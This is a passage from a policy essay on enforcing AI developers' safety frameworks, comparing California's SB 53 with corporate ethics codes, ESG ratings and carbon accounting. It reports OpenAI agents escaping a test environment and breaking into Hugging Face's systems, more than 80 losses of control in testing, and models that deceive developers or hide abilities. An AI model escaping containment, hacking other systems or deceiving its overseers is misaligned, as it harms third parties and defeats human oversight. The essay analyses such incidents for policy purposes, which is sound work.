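Langevoort (2010), in *Placebo Statutes?*, agrees that section 406 produced little of value, but puts more of the blame on Congress. In the same Act, Congress banned loans to senior executives. It could have banned other conflicts of interest, or required companies to disclose them as they arose. Instead it required companies to disclose only their codes and any changes or waivers.

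The SEC defined a waiver as approval of a "material departure" from the code, or failure to act on one that an executive officer knew about. But a typical code lets independent directors approve a conflict if the executive reports it and the terms are fair. A company with such a code could argue that an approved deal was not a departure. An American Bar Association committee asked the SEC to confirm this reading. The SEC stayed silent, and Langevoort knew of no prominent case of the SEC challenging a company for relying on it.

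On this reading, section 406 might not even have covered Enron, whose code explicitly let the board approve conflicts. Langevoort thinks Congress should have written "approval" instead of "waiver".

He also disagrees that a sound code must prohibit every conflict of interest. State company law generally allows a deal between a company and its executive if the executive discloses it and the terms are fair. Some of the 70 codes may therefore have been ordinary rather than evasive, but investors still learned almost nothing from the waiver rule.

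Langevoort doubts that a stricter rule would have exposed the worst deals, because executives take care to hide them. He thinks disclosure duties are valuable mainly because they make hiding a conflict a federal violation that someone can sue over later. This argument also applies to AI developers, which are unlikely to publish their most embarrassing failures voluntarily.

### Hewlett-Packard's aspirational code

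Investors have tried to enforce ethics codes by suing for fraud. Mark Hurd, Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, had promoted the company's code after a spying scandal. He resigned in August 2010 after an investigation into his relationship with a contractor found that he had broken the code, including by submitting inaccurate expense reports. The share price fell, and a union pension fund sued, arguing that the company had misled investors by promoting ethical standards that its chief executive was violating.

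In January 2017 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, rejected the claim. The judges considered the code "inherently aspirational", meaning it described how people ought to behave without implying that everyone did. They also doubted that investors would have relied on a document the SEC's rules required the company to publish. The D&O Diary's *Ninth Circuit* explains that companies had adopted codes because of those rules. A duty meant to make codes more useful had therefore given companies a defence against lawsuits over them.

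The defence doesn't always succeed. A New York federal court let investors sue Signet, a jewellery company, partly over statements in its code, because the company had used them to reassure investors about allegations of sexual harassment. Signet later settled for $240 million. An AI developer that cites its framework in response to a specific accusation might take on more legal risk than one that only posts it online.

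### What California can penalise

SB 53 avoids much of this difficulty because the state doesn't have to prove that anybody relied on a developer's framework. Under the text that AGORA reproduces, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to:

- comply with its own framework
- publish or send the state a required document
- report a critical safety incident
- obey the Act's ban on false statements

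The amount depends on the severity of the violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

The Act bars any frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. The Act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

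That exemption doesn't cover breaches of the framework itself. Suppose a developer honestly but wrongly believes that its framework doesn't require a particular test. It might escape a penalty for saying it had complied, but it could still owe one for skipping the test.

A California Legislature analysis shows that amendments added this exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The threshold for counting as a large company is $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is 0.2% of that. The leading developers would hardly notice a single penalty, though penalties for several violations could add up and the publicity might cost them more.

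The Act's whistleblower protections may matter more than the size of the fine, because they make a breach more likely to be discovered. If employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents have reasonable cause to tell the Attorney General about a violation, a developer may not retaliate against them for doing so. Large developers must also give those employees an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on any investigation. However, the amendments removed contractors from these protections.

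### The first disputes

In SB 53's first year, both of the main public disputes over whether a developer had broken its own framework were about OpenAI. The Midas Project's February 2026 complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex. The model's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, describes it as the first launch that OpenAI treated as High capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

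Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, describes the argument that followed. The disputed safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities. OpenAI conceded that its framework was ambiguous but said it had clarified the wording in the system card. Under that wording, the safeguards were required only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and was relying on proxies.

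Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, didn't think the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before releasing the model. The complaint is reasonable because OpenAI published its interpretation in the same document that announced the model's rating. Lawyers had similarly stripped section 406 of its effect by deciding that an approved exception wasn't a waiver. But OpenAI's rating was precautionary, and punishing the company for it could make developers less willing to assign a high rating when they are unsure.

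The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its framework, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several specialists who thought the agents had probably reached that level. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether they had, but promised to publish a technical report after a review.

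Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, agreed with those specialists but saw how OpenAI could dispute their conclusion. One way to reach the threshold involves exploiting previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels". The agents had exploited some such flaws, but perhaps not the most severe kind, which can give an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system. A company can write a precise threshold and still leave itself room to dispute whether an incident met it.

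On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring and secure test environments, broke its own internal policies, and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The court has not yet ruled on any of the allegations.

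The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The older laws let a judge order a company to change its conduct, while SB 53's penalty clause provides only for money. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants the court to require monitoring systems and secure test environments, along with penalties of $2,500 per violation. Matching one maximum penalty under SB 53 would take 400 violations, but a court may count one misleading claim as many violations if it reached many people.

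By the end of November 2026, California appeared to have imposed no penalties under SB 53. Like section 406, the law could lose much of its influence if companies conclude that nobody will enforce it.

### One framework for the law and another for the public

Nolan's two articles treat OpenAI's Preparedness Framework differently. The February article describes the company's safety commitments as legally binding in California, while the July article calls the framework voluntary. The legal status of such a document is hard to establish because some companies now have more than one framework. OpenAI, for example, also publishes the Frontier Governance Framework, which it designed to match the state laws.

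Anthropic has been more explicit about the division. When it published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, it said the document would serve as its framework for SB 53 and other regulations. It said its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what it considered best practice, even where that went beyond the law.

This arrangement has a reasonable purpose. A company can set an ambitious goal in its voluntary policy without risking a fine if the goal proves impossible. But it can also use that policy to win customers while being legally accountable only for the weaker document.

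The division may not fully protect a company. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, which could also describe a voluntary policy. Its ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk also applies no matter which document contains them. A developer could therefore break the law by claiming to follow a voluntary policy that it ignores, but probably not by openly abandoning the policy.

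In February 2026, Anthropic openly dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduces regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals, and the company will grade its own progress toward those goals.

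Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace of development and the world might become less safe. It also found that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against the most capable governments, might be impossible for a company to achieve alone.

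These are good reasons to reconsider a promise, and Anthropic published them. But it withdrew the promise as competition was making a pause more expensive, when the promise would have been most useful to outsiders. Fear of SB 53's penalties probably doesn't explain the withdrawal, since Anthropic had kept the promise out of its compliance framework. Companies can therefore weaken their promises even when nobody threatens to fine them.

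A legislature could reduce the confusion by requiring each developer to list every safety policy it publishes, mark the parts it accepts as binding, and explain any difference. Customers could then see when a promise in a company's publicity was missing from its legal framework.

### Duties that don't depend on the company's text

Rodrigues and Stegemoller propose abolishing the waiver rule. Companies would instead have to immediately disclose any deal with their chief executive, chief financial officer or chief accounting officer, regardless of their codes. A company could then no longer avoid disclosure by weakening its code.

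An equivalent rule for AI might require a developer to publish an account within 15 days of learning that one of its agents had entered someone else's computer system without permission. The rule would apply without anyone having to decide whether the incident met the company's definition of "Critical".

SB 53 already imposes a duty of this kind by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. But it defines these incidents narrowly, as certain incidents that involve death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A break-in that injures nobody and causes far less than $1 billion in damage can fall outside the definition.

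Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the Hugging Face attack fell outside the law's incident categories, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called this a mistake. The legislature had helped create the gap by amending some of the categories to require actual harm. A disclosure duty based on outside facts is therefore limited by the list of facts it covers, which companies can lobby to shorten.

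Such a duty also gives developers a reason not to look for incidents. California alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A 15-day deadline that starts on discovery never starts if the developer doesn't discover the incident, so the law would also have to require a basic standard of monitoring.

### Setting a minimum

A legislature can stop companies from relying on weak promises by setting minimum requirements itself. It might require developers to have an outside team test every new frontier model for at least 30 days before release. The developer in the opening example would then gain nothing by deleting its own promise, and a higher fine would mainly make the developer more likely to have the test done.

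Legislators could easily set the wrong minimum for outside testing time. Thirty days may be too long for a small update and too short for a model with new abilities, and developers that used to offer more may settle for what the law requires. A softer rule could require every developer to state in its framework how long outside testers will get, while allowing any answer, including no time at all. This would not directly lengthen the tests, but it would let people compare a developer that offered 30 days with one that offered two.

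California may move towards firmer requirements. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the state published recommendations for safety and security standards and ongoing oversight of developers.

Companies may challenge such rules in court. Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, describes xAI's lawsuit against another California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argues that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and to speak against its will. Other major developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, published the summaries instead of suing. A duty to run a test regulates what a company does, so it should be easier to defend against the free-speech argument than a duty to publish opinions about risk.

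### Publishing every change

SB 53 requires developers to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks within 30 days. This makes it difficult to drop a promise quietly, but the wording has gaps. A developer could apparently weaken a rule on 1 June, release a model under the new rule on 2 June and publish the change at the end of the month. It could also decide that replacing "will" with "may", as Google DeepMind did in its clause on safety cases, wasn't material enough to report.

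New interpretations of a framework are harder to catch than changes to its text. OpenAI's statement about long-range autonomy changed how readers should understand the Preparedness Framework without changing its text. A stronger rule would require developers to publish amendments and important interpretations before relying on them, along with every earlier version. Under that rule, the Midas Project could have compared OpenAI's interpretation with the text before the release.

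Publishing changes to a framework would let employees, customers and officials see what they had lost while they could still object. It would take little work, since companies already keep old drafts. It wouldn't prevent a company from weakening its framework, as Anthropic's openly announced rewrite shows.

### Liability for misleading claims

The cases against DWS, an asset manager majority-owned by Deutsche Bank, show how authorities can punish a company for not doing what it said it did. In 2021 its former head of sustainability, Desiree Fixler, publicly accused it of exaggerating its use of environmental and social criteria in its investments. The SEC investigated and found that a US subsidiary had told clients it followed a specific policy for considering ESG factors in its investment research, but had failed to implement parts of the policy adequately. The subsidiary agreed to pay $19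 million in 2023.

Prosecutors in Frankfurt fined DWS a further €25 million in April 2025 for much vaguer statements, including that the company was a "leader" in ESG and that ESG was an integral part of its "DNA". Such statements would fail the commitment test, but the prosecutors concluded that they gave a false picture of the company. DWS accepted the fine, so no court ruled on that conclusion. The company acknowledged that its marketing had sometimes been exuberant.

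The two cases suggest that boilerplate doesn't always protect a company. In the Hewlett-Packard case, investors had to show that the company had deceived them about something important to their investment, and the judges treated general language as harmless. A public authority enforcing marketing rules may have an easier task. The DWS cases took between two and nearly four years from when an insider spoke out, which is a long time compared with the life of an AI model.

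Consumer law increasingly prohibits vague environmental claims in advance. From September 27, 2026, rules under an EU directive ban general terms such as "eco-friendly" unless the company can demonstrate recognised excellent performance. A company that advertises a future target, such as climate neutrality by 2040, must publish a detailed and realistic plan with measurable, dated steps and have an independent expert check its progress regularly. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could choose whether to advertise that it will pause before a model becomes dangerous, but if it made that claim, it would have to define the danger and explain how it would pause.

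Other regulators rely on broader bans. Since May 2024 Britain's financial regulator has required sustainability claims by the firms it supervises to be fair, clear and not misleading. Since April 2025 the country's competition authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers. In the United States the Federal Trade Commission's Green Guides, last revised in 2012, advise companies not to make broad environmental claims they can't substantiate. The guides aren't binding, but the FTC can sue over deceptive claims under its general powers.

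The FTC has used the same powers to enforce privacy promises since the late 1990s, although no general federal law required most American websites to make any. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises and obtained an order requiring better conduct. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle a claim that it had violated that order. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so the large penalty came only after Facebook was accused a second time.

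The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports an argument that the FTC could treat AI promises the same way. It discusses the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary document that the White House and several AI companies released in autumn 2026. The companies promised "robust" internal controls, a team to implement them, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Cato is broadly favourable but asks who would decide whether controls were robust, and what would happen to a new developer that never signed.

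The FTC could easily prove that a company had failed to hire an auditor, but it would have much more trouble proving that the company's controls weren't robust. It would also have to show that a claim was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them, which could be difficult if they had chosen the model for its price. An advantage of SB 53's direct penalty for breaking a framework is that California needs to show only what the developer promised and what it did.

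### Do penalties make companies say less?

Companies sometimes keep quiet about good environmental work to avoid criticism, which campaigners and researchers call "greenhushing". In a 2022 survey by South Pole, a climate consultancy, about a quarter of companies with science-based climate targets didn't plan to publicise them. South Pole earns money by advising companies on such targets. Its survey relied on companies' own accounts and couldn't separate fear of legal penalties from fear of bad publicity.

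Companies can also stay silent for reasons that have little to do with legal penalties. Xavier Font and colleagues found that 31 small tourism businesses in England's Peak District mentioned only about 30% of their sustainability actions on their websites. The businesses worried that customers on holiday would feel guilty or expect less comfort.

Canada offers a clearer example of companies responding to law. In June 2024 it amended its competition law to require companies to substantiate environmental claims about their business using an internationally recognised method. The Pathways Alliance, a group of large oil sands producers, promptly removed almost everything from its website, blaming uncertainty about the new rules. In November 2025 the Canadian government proposed repealing parts of the rules, arguing that these parts had discouraged investment and led some companies to slow their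 environmental work.

The response shows that penalties can reduce what companies say, but the public may not have lost much. Canada's competition authority was already investigating whether a Pathways advertising campaign was misleading. The law worked if the removed claims were false or unsupported, but readers lost useful information if the claims were true. The number of deleted pages doesn't show which effect was larger.

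Evidence from financial reporting supports the objection more directly. In 1995 Congress protected American companies from many lawsuits over forecasts that came with proper warnings. Accounting researchers found that technology companies then published more forecasts, and did not find that the forecasts had become less accurate. Lower legal risk can therefore lead to more disclosure, at least of statements about an uncertain future, and most promises in a safety framework are statements of that kind.

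The objection is weaker where disclosure is compulsory. A developer covered by SB 53 can't remove its framework from its website the way Pathways removed its claims, but it can still make the framework vaguer or decline to promise more than the law requires. Low penalties don't guarantee ambitious promises, however. Companies wrote weak codes under section 406 even though there was almost no enforcement, and Anthropic dropped its pause promise even though it faced no fine for breaking it.

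A legislature could reduce the incentive to say less by punishing concealment much more heavily than an admitted breach. Suppose the developer in the opening example would be fined $100,000 for skipping the outside test if it announced this before releasing the model, but $100 million if it hid the fact. With a 20% chance of skipping the test, a developer that planned to be honest would expect the promise to cost it $20,000, less than under the original $1 million fine. Once it had skipped the test, hiding the fact would cost it an expected $50 million. The developer might treat the smaller fine as a cheap fee for breaking its word, but customers and officials would at least know before the release that nobody outside the company had tested the model.

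## Choosing measures that can be compared

Customers, officials and investors can pressure the worst company in an industry only if they can tell which one it is. Most sustainability reports make this difficult because companies choose different topics and measure them in different ways. Carbon emissions reporting is the main exception, and advocates of standard AI disclosures often cite it as a model.

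### What made carbon figures comparable

Most companies that report emissions follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which the World Resources Institute and a business association first published in 2001. It gives them a common unit, boundary and method of calculation.

Companies report greenhouse gas emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Gases differ in how much they warm the planet, so a company converts each one into the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same effect over 100 years. A tonne of methane counts as about 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide. It would count as about 80 over 20 years, so the choice of period is a judgement, but readers can compare the figures because companies use the same one.

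The boundary determines whose emissions count. Scope 1 covers emissions from what the company owns or controls, such as its vans. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity and heat it buys. Scope 3 covers emissions from the rest of its business chain, including its suppliers' factories and its customers' use of its products.

Companies calculate emissions from most sources by multiplying the amount of activity by a published emission factor. If a delivery company burns 100,000 litres of diesel, at about 2.7 kg of carbon dioxide per litre, its Scope 1 emissions are 270 tonnes. If it also buys 500,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity from a grid that emits 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour, its Scope 2 emissions are 200 tonnes.

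Suppose the company then hires contractors to make half its deliveries. Its Scope 1 emissions fall to 135 tonnes, though just as many vans are on the road. Someone who reads only the Scope 1 figure would see an improvement and miss that the emissions had moved to Scope 3. An AI developer could similarly improve its figures for released models by keeping a risky model in-house.

### Four sets of standards

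Carbon accounting was only one part of sustainability reporting, and several organisations tried to standardise the rest. The Global Reporting Initiative was the first, with a common list of indicators for all kinds of readers. Two mining companies that both reported on water would now report similar types of figures, but either could choose not to report on water at all.

The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), an American non-profit founded in 2011, wrote mainly for investors and set separate standards for 77 industries. A meat producer, for example, reports what share of its animals received antibiotics important in human medicine, while a software company reports its data breaches. This made it easier to compare companies within an industry. However, SASB chose topics likely to affect a company's finances, so its standards could leave out a harm that cost investors nothing.

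The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, created the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD). In 2017 the task force recommended 11 disclosures on governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. It asked companies how climate change might affect them, including how their plans would hold up under different amounts of warming. Saeri and colleagues credit the resulting reports with giving regulators a shared vocabulary and a framework to standardise. But only 4% of the companies in the task force's final review had made all 11 disclosures.

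The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) combined much of this work. Its 2023 climate standard kept the TCFD's four areas, required emissions figures for all three scopes and referred companies to SASB's industry metrics.

Suvrat Dhanorkar, who studies corporate sustainability, argues in Katie Couric Media's *Companies Are Hyping AI the Same Way They Talked Up Sustainability* that GRI and SASB metrics were the breakthrough that made companies comparable. He gives those standards too much credit. He also notes that sustainability reporting took more than 25 years to go from its first framework to mandatory standards, which is a fair warning for AI.

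### What the standards did not fix

A figure can have the right unit and still measure the wrong thing. In an article for ESCP, a European business school, Frank Figge writes that CGN Power, a Chinese nuclear company, appeared to have reported 16.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, 40% more than all of China emits in a year. Refinitiv, a financial data vendor, had recorded a similar figure as the company's emissions. The accounting firm that provided limited assurance on the report pointed to a lower figure elsewhere in it, about 164 million tonnes.

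Both figures turned out to be emissions the company claimed to have helped avoid. Figge had trouble finding its actual emissions, even though the company was listed in Hong Kong, where the stock exchange's rules covered them. He was less worried by the original error than by how far it had spread unnoticed.

Companies that follow the rules can also produce figures that are hard to compare. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol has two ways to calculate Scope 2 emissions. One uses the average emissions of the local grid, while the other takes account of a company's electricity contracts. A company that buys renewable energy certificates might report zero by the second method while a neighbour on the same grid reports 200 tonnes.

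Scope 3 figures are often rough estimates. If a carmaker estimates the emissions from the steel it buys by multiplying what it spends by the industry's average emissions per dollar, switching to a cleaner supplier at the same price won't change the result.

### Why ESG raters disagree

Rating agencies turn this information into scores. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ESG ratings of six major agencies and found an average correlation of 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Credit ratings from the two largest credit rating agencies have a correlation above 0.9.

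An ESG rating is roughly a set of category scores, each multiplied by a weight and added together. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how much of the disagreement came from each part of that calculation:

| Source of disagreement | What it means | Share of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Two agencies both rate labour practices, but one uses staff turnover and the other uses lawsuits by workers | 56% |
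| Scope | One agency counts lobbying and another ignores it | 38% |
| Weights | Both count lobbying, but one thinks it matters more | 6% |

They also found that an agency that scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in others. An analyst's general impression of a company may therefore influence scores that are supposed to be separate.

More disclosure may not make companies easier to compare. *Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?*, by Dane Christensen, George Serafeim and Anywhere Sikochi (2022), found that ratings agencies disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. It also compared companies subject to mandatory disclosure rules with companies that weren't, before and after the rules took effect, and concluded that more disclosure leads to more disagreement. A plausible reason is that when a company publishes nothing about workplace safety,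 every agency has to guess or give a low default score, but when it publishes injury figures, training budgets and a list of accidents, each agency has to decide which of them matter and what a good result would be. Agencies also disagreed more about outcomes than about policies, which are easier to score because a company either has one or doesn't.

A legislature that only requires developers to publish more about AI safety could therefore leave readers less sure which developer is safer. The legislature also has to decide how developers measure what they publish.

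### How weights can reverse a ranking

In an invented example, a rater gives two AI developers scores out of 100:

| | Governance | Evaluations | Security | Total with weights of 60/20/20 | Total with weights of 20/60/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 80 | 40 | 50 | 66 | 50 |
| Firm B | 50 | 70 | 60 | 56 | 64 |

With security fixed at 20% of the weight, Firm A wins by 10 points if governance gets 60% and loses by 14 if evaluations get 60%. The ranking reverses when governance gets about 43%. Neither set of weights is wrong. A government worried about executives overruling their safety staff might prefer to give governance more weight, and a hospital choosing a model might prefer to give evaluations more.

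If the rater publishes the three scores, readers can deal with this problem by applying their own weights. A measurement problem is harder to correct. Suppose firm A got its 80 on governance for having a safety committee, but a second rater checks whether the committee has ever delayed a launch and gives A a 30. A now loses by 56 to 36, even with the weights that favoured it. Readers can't find out which rater measured governance better by changing the weights.

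### Three ratings of AI developers

Outsiders already rate AI developers in several ways. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, gave 13 companies a point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclosed, such as where they got their training data. SaferAI's researchers scored only the text of safety frameworks. Five developers appear in all three:

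| Developer | Future of Life Institute: overall grade | Future of Life Institute: safety framework grade | Wan and colleagues: rank among these five | Stelling and colleagues: framework score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 1 | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 3 | 33% |
| Google or Google DeepMind | C | C | 2 | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 4 | 21% |
| xAI | F | D | 5 | 16% |

All three rank Anthropic first and xAI last, so they agree more than the ESG comparison might suggest, but they rank the three developers in between differently. The differences grow with a wider set of companies. For example, DeepSeek ranks just above Meta for transparency but four places below it in the *AI Safety Index*.

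Much of the difference between the ratings comes from their scope. IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the transparency index, the highest score in its history, but the other two ratings don't cover the company. The index gives points for disclosure, including 29 for information about training data and computing power, so a company can score well without strong safeguards against weapons development.

The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to grade companies' frameworks, but had its own experts do the scoring. The experts gave Anthropic a respectable-sounding B-, while Stelling and colleagues gave it 34%, which sounds like a failure. The experts also ranked Google DeepMind above Meta, while Stelling and colleagues had Meta one point ahead. The two groups may have judged differently, but they were also reading different documents, since both companies had revised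 their frameworks between the two assessments.

Changing the weights given to each area of the *AI Safety Index* makes little difference at the top of the ranking. Anthropic leads in five of the six areas. OpenAI leads in the other, risk assessment, but both get a C+ for it, so OpenAI could come first only if risk assessment counted far more than most of the other areas. OpenAI's letter grades match or beat Google DeepMind's in every area. Further down, by the letter grades, Z.ai, a Chinese developer, would rank above Meta once current harms received about 45% of the weight, compared with 17% in the published average.

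Readers can't break the grades down any further, because the institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within each area and keeps its experts' individual grades confidential. An expert who trusted a company's leaders could have given it the benefit of the doubt in several areas, as ESG analysts seem to do, and nobody outside the institute could tell.

Comparing years is harder still. Wan and colleagues report that the average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025 and conclude that earlier progress has been lost. According to Stanford CRFM's summary of the same results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), they had also changed the indicators, making several harder to satisfy. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. Some of the drop in scores was real, since AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the computing power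 and energy it used for training. The published averages don't show how much of the rest came from the new indicators.

### Candidate measures for AI safety

A single grade is convenient for a newspaper but a poor basis for a legal duty. Individual measures are more promising, if they have something like carbon's unit, boundary and method. The main candidates differ a great deal in how close they come:

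| Measure | Unit | Boundary to settle | Method to settle | Easy way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability test results | Score on a named test | Model version; safeguards on or off | Question format, number of attempts, help given to the model | Choose an easier test or make less effort to get a high score |
| Incident count | Incidents per million hours of use | In-house use, testing and customer use | Definition of an incident; how the developer monitors for them | Monitor less |
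| Time from discovery to disclosure | Days | Which incidents count; disclosure to the public or only to officials | When the clock starts | Delay the official "discovery" |
| Security level | Type of attacker the developer could keep out | Which models, staff and data centres | An agreed test of the defences | Award yourself a high level |
| Safeguard test results | Cost of getting past the safeguards | Which dangerous uses and methods of attack | Same tester, budget and rules for every model | Block only the attacks on the tester's list |
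| OECD Hiroshima report | None; written answers | The company largely decides | Common questions | Answer in boilerplate |

The capability tests show why a shared method matters. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 had both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Reading this, an official would have concluded that the new model was no better at it. But Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that OpenAI had used a version in which the model chose one correct answer. When the test's makers later asked both models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have hit a ceiling that hid the improvement. (The test's makers hadn't yet published their recommended method when OpenAI released its report.)

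*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common 28-item template for reporting tests of this kind. A developer has to say, for example, how many questions the test contained, which version of the model took it, whether safeguards were active, how human experts did on it, and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

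The template standardises the reporting and leaves developers free to choose their tests. A developer could complete every item for a test that was far too easy, but an expert reading the report could then see that, which is often impossible now.

Reed and colleagues, who all helped write STREAM, applied it to three model reports published before it. For its best-reported test, OpenAI's report at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 items that applied, and Anthropic's 11 of 23. Google DeepMind's satisfied at most 5 of 19 for any test. It gave scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro but no human results to compare them with. When Reed and colleagues added human results, the model outscored experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. The virology comparison was uneven, though, because the people had taken a harder version of the test.

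For 16 of the template's 23 items, at least one of the three reports satisfied the item in full or in part, so most of the template covers information that some developer has already published. None of the reports gave an example question or stated what evidence would have proved its conclusion wrong.

Two developers can label even identical results differently. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) notes that developers differ substantially in how they define and test their thresholds. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) write in *Safety Frameworks and Standards* that frameworks often don't connect a threshold to how severe or how likely the harm would be. A "High" rating from one developer therefore can't be converted to another's scale the way methane emissions can be converted to their carbon dioxide equivalent.

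AI incident counts are harder to compare than workplace injury figures, which seem to be their closest equivalent. American employers often report injuries per 200,000 hours worked, roughly the annual hours of 100 full-time staff, but AI developers don't publish a comparable number of hours for their agents. Developers also find incidents by looking for them, whereas injured workers usually come forward. Without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and how closely its competitors watched their own agents, nobody can say whether the 80 or more losses of control in California's complaint are a bad result or a sign of good monitoring.

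Time to disclosure can be counted in days, but the result depends on when the count starts. In the earlier invented example, an agent broke into a supplier's server on 3 March and the developer published an account on 21 March. If the developer claims to have discovered the break-in on 20 March, when a newspaper identified it, it can report a delay of one day instead of the 18 days since the break-in. A rule could reduce this problem by making developers publish three dates for each incident: when it happened, when anyone at the company first had evidence of it, and when the company disclosed it. A long gap between the first two would suggest weak monitoring, and a long gap between the last two would suggest reluctance to publish.

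In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels based on which attackers a developer could stop from stealing its model weights, from amateurs to the best-resourced governments. This gives developers a common scale, but not a common way to prove where they are on it. A claimed level is more precise than a general promise of security, but readers must still take it on trust until someone checks the defences. The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess what companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it.

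Safeguard tests currently come closest to carbon's combination of unit, boundary and method. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested four leading models under identical conditions. Its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports what an attacker would have to spend to get past each model's safeguards reliably. Makers of safes have long used a similar measure. A common American rating certifies that a safe withstood a skilled attack with tools for 15 or 30 minutes. FAR.AI has also proposed a minimum standard for blocking a set of widely accessible attacks, and the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that several frontier models don't yet meet it. The standard's main weakness is that a developer could pass by blocking those attacks and little else. The attacker's cost also measures only how hard it is to get dangerous help from a model, not how useful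 that help would be.

The OECD runs the least demanding scheme. In 2025 it launched a reporting framework for companies to show how they apply the code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. Companies all answer the same questions, which makes their reports easier to read side by side. But they write the answers themselves, as text, and Saeri and colleagues describe the framework as "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". It resembles the early GRI guidelines more than a carbon account. The *AI Safety Index* still has an indicator for whether a company submitted a report, which repeats the old mistake of giving credit just for having a document.

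### What a rule could standardise now

A regulator could start with the facts that developers already have and only need to present consistently. It could require a STREAM-style template for every dangerous-capability test. So far STREAM covers only a particular kind of chemical and biological test, but McCaslin and colleagues expect it to be fairly easy to extend to cyberattacks and other risks. The regulator could require the three incident dates at the same time.

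Reports on in-house use are another good candidate. California, New York and the EU all expect developers to assess the risks of using their own models, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the think tank IAPS, offers a single format meant to satisfy all three. IAPS notes that Anthropic made Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available internally at least six weeks before announcing it. Measures that begin at release would not cover that period, much as a Scope 1 emissions figure does not cover the contractor's vans.

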